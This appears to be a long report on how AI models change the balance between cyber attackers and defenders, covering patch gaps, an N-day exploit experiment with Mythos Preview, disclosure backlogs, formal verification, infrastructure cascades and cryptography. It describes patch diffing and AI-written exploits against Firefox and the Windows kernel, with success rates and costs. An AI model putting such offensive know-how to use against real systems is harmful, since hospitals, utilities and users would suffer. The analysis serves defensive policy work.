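An open-weight model that can exploit serious flaws does much less harm if defenders have already removed most of them. The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured is therefore the time that everyone who writes or runs software has to do so. Finding a flaw now takes less time than the steps that follow. AI models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

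### From discovery to installation

Someone first has to check that the flaw is real by reproducing it, working out whether an attacker could reach that part of the program, and looking for earlier reports of it. Anthropic has six outside security firms check the possible flaws that Claude finds in open-source software. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six.

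The finder next reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862. Some of the other 4,147 were already known, and many were still waiting to be reported. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* attributes this backlog to a shortage of reviewers at Anthropic and its partners. After reporting a flaw, the finder by convention keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix becomes available if the maintainers produce one sooner.

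Anthropic reported in May that writing a fix for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time.

A fix can't protect users until it is in a version they can install. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found that 18 Firefox fixes took a median of 19 days to go from the public source code to a release. Developers also sometimes fix the main copy of a program's code but not a version that people are using. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for these "backport gaps". According to Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, they used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, presumably for attackers too.

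The last step is installing the patch. IT teams often test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many patches require downtime, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* points out. Downtime held up the dialysis wholesaler's administrator for 19 days, which was still quick compared with the 43-day average in Verizon's data.

Suppose a serious flaw gets a fix in two weeks, the fix waits 19 days for a release, and a well-run company has it on nearly all its computers 11 days after that. The whole process takes 44 days, and attackers can see the fix for the last 30. These figures come from different programs, so the total is only an illustration, and it favors defenders because it leaves out the time a flaw spends waiting for someone to check it.

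### Why a fix also helps attackers

Suppose the patch for the wholesaler's gateway adds one line of code that rejects user names longer than 64 characters. Anyone who compares the old and new versions will notice the line and guess that a longer name harms an unpatched gateway. This comparison, called patch diffing, leaves an attacker with a few lines to study instead of a whole program.

Finding a flaw by studying its fix is easiest with open-source software. Microsoft, by contrast, ships Windows as compiled files, which are hard for people to read, so an attacker has to use tools that partly reconstruct the code. But a software maker can't keep a fix from attackers while sending it to all its customers, because attackers can be customers too.

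Patch diffing used to be slow, specialised work, which gave defenders time. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that an exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks to become public. The security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

Attackers may not have to wait for the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the details secret for 90 days protects users less than it did. Madhavapeddy wants faster patches and faster releases. The case for faster releases is especially strong for the 19 days that a typical Firefox fix spent in public view before anyone could install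 it, since users gain nothing from that wait. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since begun releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

### The N-day experiment

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of how much AI had shortened the attackers' delay. They used the 18 Firefox fixes, all of them to the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. For each fix, they gave a model with no internet access the changed lines, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. The model first had to write a file that crashed the old copy but not the new one, which proved that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine should never be able to reach.

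They also chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For these, the model had no source code. It started with an ordinary user's access to a test machine and had to gain full control.

| Result | Firefox (18 patches) | Windows kernel (21 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview triggered the flaw | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 triggered the flaw | 11 | 15 |
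| Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. If someone had started the model when Mozilla published that first fix, the exploit would have been ready about 18 days before users could install the repaired version. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

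Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for automatically updating company computers, is relatively fast by current standards. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues say that on this schedule, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device received the update.

The results also cast doubt on how administrators decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and it used one rated "unlikely" to take full control of the machine. Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do, so an administrator who patches low-rated flaws last may be wrongly assuming that they are still hard to exploit.

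#### What the test left out

Besides writing an exploit, real attackers have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the full browser's additional protections, so a real attack would need at least one more exploit. All the Windows flaws were useful only to someone who could already run programs on the machine.

The times are also best cases. Xiao and colleagues ran each task three times and reported the fastest success, and for Firefox they added the fastest crash time to the fastest exploit time. An attacker who ran the model once might take much longer or fail. The researchers had also picked out the security fixes in advance, while an attacker watching Mozilla's code would have to spot them among ordinary changes.

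On the other hand, they made the task harder by removing the test that Mozilla's developers publish with a fix, which can show how to trigger the flaw. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, but an attacker needs only one success to take over a machine, and Microsoft's monthly patches give attackers more flaws to try.

The biggest omission in June was that few criminals could use Mythos Preview. Within months, though, Lee was writing Firefox exploits with the free GLM-5.3. Against a group with that model, the wholesaler's administrator might have had to install the gateway patch the day it came out.

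### The repair backlog

A short patch gap helps only when a patch exists. Anthropic's dashboard, which went public on 22 May 2026, showed that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, copied the figures to a security mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and points out that Anthropic uses "disclosed" to mean reported to maintainers, not made public.

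*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines the next update. Patrick Garrity works at VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. The September figure for reports below is approximate and comes from his analysis. The other figures are Anthropic's.

| Date | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Known to have a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
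| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May, around 17% by September and 12% by November. The share fell in the autumn because the number of reports roughly doubled. Many of the new reports had not gone through the outside check. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports by May, some because maintainers asked for them, and 3,225 by November.

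In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: the 90 days had only just begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were already overloaded. The first reason no longer applies, because the 90 days from 22 May ended on 20 August. In early September, the number of known patches was still only about a quarter of the number of flaws reported by May. Unannounced fixes may explain part of the shortfall, but there is plenty of evidence of overload. Help Net Security cites a July survey by the company Echo of more than 80 senior American security leaders, in which 37% said the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was detecting more flaws than they could fix.

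Some organisations fix flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month, according to the NCSC's Richard Horne. Companies using Claude Security, which scans a customer's own code, fixed over 2,100 in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a period of private coordination.

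So the backlog comes mostly from a shortage of people in particular places, and more reports make it worse unless someone filters them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The title is a fair summary of the problem, because even after that filtering someone still has to make 99 repairs.

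#### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the May update. He complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, said there was "something fishy about the data", and objected to having to trust Anthropic without the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. That objection is still reasonable for finding flaws, where Epoch AI was also unsure, but the N-day results make it much weaker for writing exploits. Anthropic has published more since June, though outsiders still can't examine most of the findings.

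VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) objects that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed in November, while the dashboard reported 629 patches on the same date. The ledger also listed about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

VulnCheck's own research suggests that the ledger, which marks 217 flaws as fixed, is incomplete. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known flaws, to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's count of fixes. The true number of fixes is therefore probably closer to the dashboard's 629, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm all of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and found the criticism partly justified. Cornelißen also notes that neither count includes flaws that partners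 such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

VulnCheck also asks how the share of findings confirmed as real could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. Both could happen because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers never intend to fix it. The 94.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. At the heavily audited curl project, maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess. That service leaves maintainers to check its findings, and less audited projects would probably receive a higher share of valid reports.

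The severity ratings are a bigger problem. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers had agreed on only 51.3%. A backlog of several thousand flaws is less alarming if nearly half of the supposedly serious ones are less severe than Claude rated them.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that the project worked, because it aimed to fix flaws before attackers used them.

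### The deadline set by open models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, a free model of similar ability would arrive between 7 August and 7 November. By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws. At that rate:

- fixes per day = 97 / 45 ≈ 2.16
- fixed after 4 months (122 days) = 2.16 × 122 ≈ 263, or 16% of the 1,596
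- fixed after 7 months (214 days) = 2.16 × 214 ≈ 461, or 29%

Even with the longer lag, more than 1,100 of the flaws would still be unfixed when the free model arrived. Maintainers would fix the last of them in April 2028.

The calculation assumes that repairs began on 7 April and continue at a constant pace, that nobody reports more flaws, that all flaws matter equally, that a fix protects everyone as soon as it exists, and that the free model can find every flaw on the list. Assuming a constant pace may be too pessimistic, because repairs tend to cluster near the end of the 90 days. Assuming that fixes protect everyone immediately is far too optimistic.

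Maintainers sped up, fixing about 3 flaws a day from late May to early September and 3.8 a day from then until 2 November. By that date they had fixed 629, 40% more than they would have at the May rate. But reports had arrived at about 21 a day since May, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At 3.8 fixes a day, clearing those would take more than three years.

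The free models came roughly on schedule. The dashboard showed 421 patches when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the beginning of September, and a little over 600 when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws on the original May list, 967 of those 1,596 flaws (61%) would have remained unpatched.

By May, maintainers had received reports of an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws and had patched 75. At that pace, they would patch about two-thirds of the 530 within seven months. But Anthropic had confirmed another 827 flaws of similar severity that it had not yet reported. Including those, the share patched would fall to about a quarter.

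Attackers may not know about a flaw that is still open. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can search for flaws but doesn't get Anthropic's list, and might search for months without finding a particular flaw on it. Some evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. In September, Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck expects such overlaps to become more common the longer findings go unreported. Nobody has measured how much of the list an attacker with an open model would rediscover, which is the largest unknown in this comparison.

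#### Adding the machines that never get a patch

Fixes also have to reach machines. If r is the share of flaws that have a fix, and i is the share of affected machines that have installed a typical fix, then:

share of openings still usable = 1 − r × i

An "opening" here is one flaw on one machine, and the formula treats every flaw as affecting the same number of machines. If r is 29%, the seven-month figure, and 90% of machines install each fix, about 74% of the openings are still usable. If maintainers had fixed every flaw, 10% would still be usable.

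Some machines never receive fixes, perhaps because the manufacturer has gone out of business or nobody remembers the machine is there. For these machines, i is zero, and every vulnerability stays exploitable however fast maintainers work. Releasing a fix can even make these machines less safe, because attackers can learn about the vulnerability from the fix, and the machine will stay vulnerable for as long as it is connected.

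The lag therefore protects some systems much more than others. Four months was enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws and deliver the fixes through automatic browser updates. Volunteers with a long list of reports needed far more time, and another four months would not help a machine that nobody updates.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see what breaks, supports the optimists. Anthropic recalls that when people first used fuzzers on a large scale, others worried that attackers would find more flaws, and attackers did. But defenders gained more in the end, and fuzzers now run constantly on important open-source code through a project called OSS-Fuzz. AI could follow the same course, although unlike fuzzers, which only find crashes, models can also write exploits.

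Defenders can also search new code before attackers can, because a company can scan it before release. A flaw caught then has no patch gap, since attackers have no public fix to study and customers have nothing to install. If scanning before release becomes routine and attackers have no better model than developers do, new software should contain steadily fewer flaws that attackers can find. Xiao and colleagues also recommend avoiding new flaws by rewriting critical parts of software in languages such as Rust, which prevent most mistakes in handling memory.

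#### Proving that code is safe

The most ambitious defence is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has some property, with a computer checking each step of the proof. It used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to fix bugs before the proof would work.

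The project started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a library many inputs through a particular entry point, and passes if nothing crashes. The proof covers all the inputs at once. Roughly, it has this form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, running the test program on x ends normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are about 2^512,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so testing could never cover them all. Automated testing missed the old FFmpeg flaw, for example, but a proof of this kind would have had to cover any input that triggered it.

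The guarantee is narrower than "123 safe libraries" because it covers only 239 entry points in a modelled version of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which are considerably harder to model. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) described a proof that covers a complete run of a compiled x86 program on Linux. The proof was for one program and experts guided the AI models, but it shows that the method can also work on common hardware.

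A deeper limit is that a proof covers only what somebody thought to state, so as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate software into formal language and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this excellent bug-finding, but say it doesn't answer whether the code is correct.

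Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a genuine bank. Proving that the software never crashes wouldn't by itself rule out this flaw, because a program can accept a forged certificate and still finish normally. And no proof about the wholesaler's software would have removed the password from the old script.

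Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois, a formal-methods company, would benefit if customers agreed. The argument is plausible for new code and for widely shared libraries, where one proof protects many users, but much less plausible for other software already in use.

#### Old equipment and the single opening

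Attackers have a simple advantage in numbers. If an organisation has n machines facing the internet, and each independently has a chance q of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

For a hospital group with 200 such machines and a 1% chance for each, P is 87%. Patching 99% of machines in time would be a very good record, but the attacker would probably still find a way in. Reducing q to 0.1% would lower P to 18%. Defenders can therefore overcome the disadvantage, but only with reliability that is hard for people to achieve by hand. Getting in is only the first step of an attack, and each later step gives the hospital another chance to stop it.

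AI speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it can't speed up every part of defenders' work. A model can write a fix in minutes, yet a factory may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to install it. Xiao and colleagues single out industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets, which often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the manufacturer can change. Attackers used to ignore many of these devices because an exploit for an obscure model wasn't worth a month of an expert's time. At $2,000 or less per exploit, more of these devices are worth attacking, and the number grows as the price falls.

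People disagree about which side AI favours partly because they have different software in mind. Defenders can plausibly gain the advantage within a few years for a browser that updates itself, or a library whose developers scan every change. Equipment that stays in use for decades will favour attackers until someone replaces it. The transition is the most dangerous time for both kinds of software, because models are exposing old flaws faster than people can repair them. Anthropic hopes software will be much safer in the long run, but it also describes the transition as a source of new risks.

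Organisations that can't patch in time can still use protections that don't depend on a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. The wholesaler's dialysis clinics could also keep their older machines off the internet, so that an attacker with a working exploit couldn't reach them directly.

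## Following an attack into infrastructure, finance and shared software

The harm from the ransomware attack on the dialysis wholesaler to its forty clinics depends on how much stock they hold. Suppose each keeps three days of supplies. If the wholesaler resumes deliveries after two days, patients are unaffected. If it takes five, patients begin to miss treatment on the fourth day, and already busy hospitals have to take them in. This is a cascading failure, in which one system's failure causes others that rely on it to fail.

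Now suppose the wholesaler recovers in two days, but a flood had closed the roads for the two days before the attack. The clinics have three days of stock, so they run out after four days without a delivery, although they could have coped with either the flood or the attack alone. "Compounding" can mean that an attack sets off further failures or that it makes an existing crisis harder to handle. In both cases, an attack hurts hardly anyone except its direct victim unless the disruption passes a threshold, such as the three days that the clinics' stock lasts. Two attacks that take equal skill can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

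### From the office network to the control room

Power companies, waterworks and factories generally run an office network, which handles email and invoices, and a control network, which carries commands to pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An intruder who wants a physical effect usually has to get from the office network to the control network and then know what to do there.

The attack that cut off power in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015 is among the best documented. The SANS Institute, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, published a reconstruction in 2016. The attackers had spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional power companies before they cut the power.

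| Step | What the attackers did in 2015 | How much AI would help now |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Emailed staff documents that carried malware | A lot |
| Exploring the office network | Collected passwords | A lot |
| Reaching the control network | Logged in remotely with those passwords, which were enough on their own | A lot here, but little if the two networks have no connection |
| Preparing | Studied each company's control software and wrote faulty firmware for substation devices | Somewhat, though the attackers still need devices to test it on |
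| Cutting the power | Took over operators' screens and opened the breakers | Little, because the screens made this easy |
| Slowing the recovery | Wiped computers, installed the faulty firmware and flooded a call centre with calls | Somewhat |

About 225,000 customers lost power. Engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the power companies were still operating partly by hand months later.

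The first three steps are close to what models already do in AISI's simulated networks. The later ones are harder to judge. A newer version of Mythos Preview sometimes finished the Cooling Tower range, so models can do some of this work in a small, undefended plant. But the investigators thought the 2015 attackers had probably tested their firmware on real devices first. A model can read a substation device's manual, but someone would still have to buy the device to run that kind of test.

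Attackers can reach some equipment from the internet without going through an office network. In October 2026, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in French supermarkets until the food thawed. According to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026), the refrigeration systems were old, no longer received updates, and were connected to the internet with default passwords. The NCSC's Richard Horne said this was not an AI attack. The attack needed so little skill that AI would mainly have helped the hackers find more refrigerators. British shops had the same equipment, and NCSC staff worked through the night to warn them.

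Horne also listed sluice gates and dams among the equipment that computers now control. Water systems usually fail more slowly than power grids because they store water. If an attacker stops a pump, the water in the tanks may last for hours, which gives staff time to restart the pump by hand. Poisoning the supply would be much harder than stopping a pump, since the attacker would have to change the chemical dosing and get past the alarms and laboratory tests.

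#### Hospitals and factories

Attackers can harm a hospital by cutting off the records and test results doctors need to treat people, without touching a control system. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. Without quick tests to match patients' blood types, doctors used more type O blood, which is safe for most people, and this helped cause a national shortage. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The attackers needed no medical knowledge, so AI that is good at breaking into ordinary office networks would help with the whole attack.

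The damage can also spread through a company's suppliers. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack that stopped its car factories in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such events, estimated the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion across some 5,000 organisations, with the carmaker bearing more than half. The NCSC said the attack contributed to British growth of only 0.1% in that quarter (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

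### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

In 2026 the NCSC made three forecasts about AI and attacks on Britain, using a fixed government scale on which "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "highly likely" roughly 80–90%.

| Forecast for 2028 | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Criminals or states use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | Highly likely |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology | Highly likely |
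| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue geopolitical goals | Highly likely |

The first and third come from the annual review of 3 November. The second is older, and EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces its "highly likely" to a parliamentary answer in July. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture that Horne gave at the defence think tank in June. It uses only "likely", and adds that the exploitation would be "at scale". The parliamentary answer is probably the better guide to the likelihood, since the lecture summary may use "likely" in its everyday sense.

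A single attack would be enough to make the ransomware forecast come true. Suppose criminals make 20 ransomware attacks on British infrastructure before the deadline, and each has a 10% chance of involving AI-powered malware. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, which is "highly likely" even though AI plays no part in most of the attacks. The forecast also doesn't indicate how much damage the attack would do, so one that disabled a water company's billing system for a week would count.

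The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to states. Horne also said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and is the state best placed to do so, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Intending to be able to attack does not mean that China plans to attack this year.

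Across all sectors, the agency rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before. The fall may partly reflect how the agency classifies incidents, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that AI was already increasing the number of serious attacks. The figures end just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dated to September.

### Banks and payments

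If an attack stops a large bank from sending payments but not from receiving them, other banks' money builds up there and those banks begin to run short. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, modelled this for the American payment network in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*. They estimated that disabling any one of the five most active banks would impair 38% of the network on average. If other banks reacted by hoarding cash, the missed payments could total more than 2.5 times the country's daily output.

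That model dates from 2020, so it describes how a failure would spread but not how likely AI makes one. Central banks could also stop much of the spread by lending to banks that run short of cash, if they understood the problem in time.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in November 2023, when ransomware hit the American brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage couldn't settle trades in US government bonds electronically, so it reportedly sent the details across Manhattan on a USB stick. It temporarily owed another bank about $9 billion, and its parent put in money to cover the debt. Trading in the bond market was somewhat disrupted for a day or two and then recovered.

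The International Monetary Fund reported in April 2024 that the largest losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion, but that no incident had yet threatened a whole financial system. The report came before models could take over company networks on their own.

PauseAI warns that attackers could steal money from banks or manipulate the stock market. Theft alone rarely causes wider disruption. In 2016, thieves used false transfer orders to try to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. They got away with $81 million, and other banks' payments continued normally. An attack on a shared supplier is more worrying. Eisenbach and colleagues note that outside service providers connect banks that otherwise have little to do with each other, and a small provider probably has a weaker security team than a large bank. AI has shown its clearest gains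 against weakly defended targets.

### Attacks timed with war or disaster

Attackers can time an attack to coincide with a disaster, which would rarely happen by chance. If a region has one ten-day crisis a year, an attack that starts on a random day and disrupts services for five days has only about a 4% chance of overlapping with it.

Russia has combined cyberattacks with military attacks in Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite service Ukraine's military relied on. The same attack cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which do not seem to have been a target. That October, according to the security company Mandiant, Russian military hackers opened circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation during a wave of missile strikes on the power system. Repair crews who might have handled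 either problem alone had to deal with both at once.

Cold weather, like war, can make an attack on a power grid more harmful. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for a failed attack on Poland's grid in December 2025. According to the NCSC, 500,000 people could have lost electricity in the middle of winter.

Attackers who wanted to strike at a chosen time used to have to break in long beforehand. American agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a future conflict. Keeping access for that long takes patience and gives defenders years to find the intruders.

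Faster attacks could remove much of that work. Some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to administrator-level access in under three hours, while a flood or heatwave lasts days. A criminal group can therefore wait for a disaster to start, then pick a hospital or power company that is already struggling and has the most reason to pay quickly. None of the documented ARTEX attacks seems to have worked this way, but such an attack would take no more skill than those did.

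### A thousand organisations and one flaw

So far each cascade has started with one victim. Shared software can produce a thousand victims on the same morning.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each run different software, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious attack this year. Another 1,000 all run the same program, which has one flaw. The chance that somebody exploits it this year is also 1%, but if that happens, all 1,000 fail at the same time.

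| | 1,000 independent risks of 1% | One shared flaw with a 1% chance of use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of victims | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no victims | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail at once | 1 in 10^2000 | 1% |

If every victim loses the same amount, the two cases have equal expected losses. In the first, there will almost certainly be a few victims every year, so an insurer could price the risk quite confidently. In the second, there will usually be none, and people may take that as proof that the program is safe.

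A victim loses more when everyone else is a victim too. Suppose recovery takes a specialist team one week, and the country has 20 such teams. Ten victims scattered over a year can each get a team at once, for a total of 10 organisation-weeks of disruption. If all 1,000 organisations fail together, the teams need 50 weeks to restore them all. The average victim is down for 25.5 weeks, and the total is 25,500 organisation-weeks. With a 1% chance of that happening, the expected disruption is 255 organisation-weeks, about 25 times as much as in the first case. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases, so all of the difference comes from waiting for a team.

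The example exaggerates, because some real organisations that share a program will have patched it and others will have put it behind a second layer of protection. But something close to it happened in June 2017, when Russian military hackers put destructive malware, later named NotPetya, into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware spread far beyond Ukraine and did about $10 billion of damage, by the American government's estimate.

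AI could raise the 1%. In October 2026, governments and companies hurried to install security updates after an AI-assisted search found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. ABC News reports that the flaws could in theory let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. In this case, the people who found the flaws reported them. The 70% is an upper limit on the share of sites that could have failed, since not every site that uses PHP would have been equally exposed.

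AI also affects how many of the 1,000 an attacker can deal with. A gang working through each network by hand might have managed a few dozen before the rest installed a fix. With agents, it could try thousands, as the attackers who got into ConnectWise's backup service did.

Shared software does give defenders one large advantage, because a single repair can protect all 1,000 organisations. If a developer gives the program's maintainers early access to a new model and they fix the flaw before anyone else can find it, the 1% chance of a mass failure from that flaw largely disappears. Giving the same early access to one organisation that runs its own separate software would prevent an average of 0.01 break-ins.

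### Encryption as a shared dependency

Almost every organisation on the internet relies on the same few methods of public-key cryptography. These let a browser check that a bank's website is genuine, and let two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. The certificate flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL was a mistake in one library, which an update could fix. But if the mathematics behind a method is weak, every program that uses the method is weak too, and all of them need to replace it.

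A large enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break the most common cryptographic methods. Nobody has built one that large, but NIST, the American standards agency, has already approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

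#### The lattice results

A typical lattice problem gives an attacker a table of numbers A and a list of numbers b, where

b = As + e

and the attacker has to find the secret s. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. Ordinary algebra would solve this if it weren't for e, a list of small random errors. In the best earlier attacks, the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. NIST's two standards use tables with a repeating structure to save time and space, and cryptographers had long wondered whether that structure would also help attackers.

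On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits the structure. It solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. This doesn't by itself break the standards, because slower growth makes an attack faster only on large enough problems. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 512, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^729. The new attack becomes faster only when n is above about 9,100.

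The real attack is in a similar position. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) was written by a panel of cryptographers, some of whom saw the results two weeks early. It concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The attack also needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no improved attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system, and no improved quantum attack on systems without the repeating structure. Some of its other results make those systems look safer than before.

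*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) agrees that the algorithms do not break lattice cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the underlying mathematics as only slightly weaker. NIST said on 3 December that it was still confident in its standards.

CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and whether an improved version would threaten the real standards is an open question. It still recommends moving to those standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far less effort. To reduce the shared risk, it recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, designing systems so that engineers can swap a method quickly, and approving more alternatives. The 1,000 organisations are also safer if they don't all depend on the same thing.

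#### The unpublished discoveries

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious problem that same week. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had told the US government but have not said publicly which methods are weak or how much work an attack would take.

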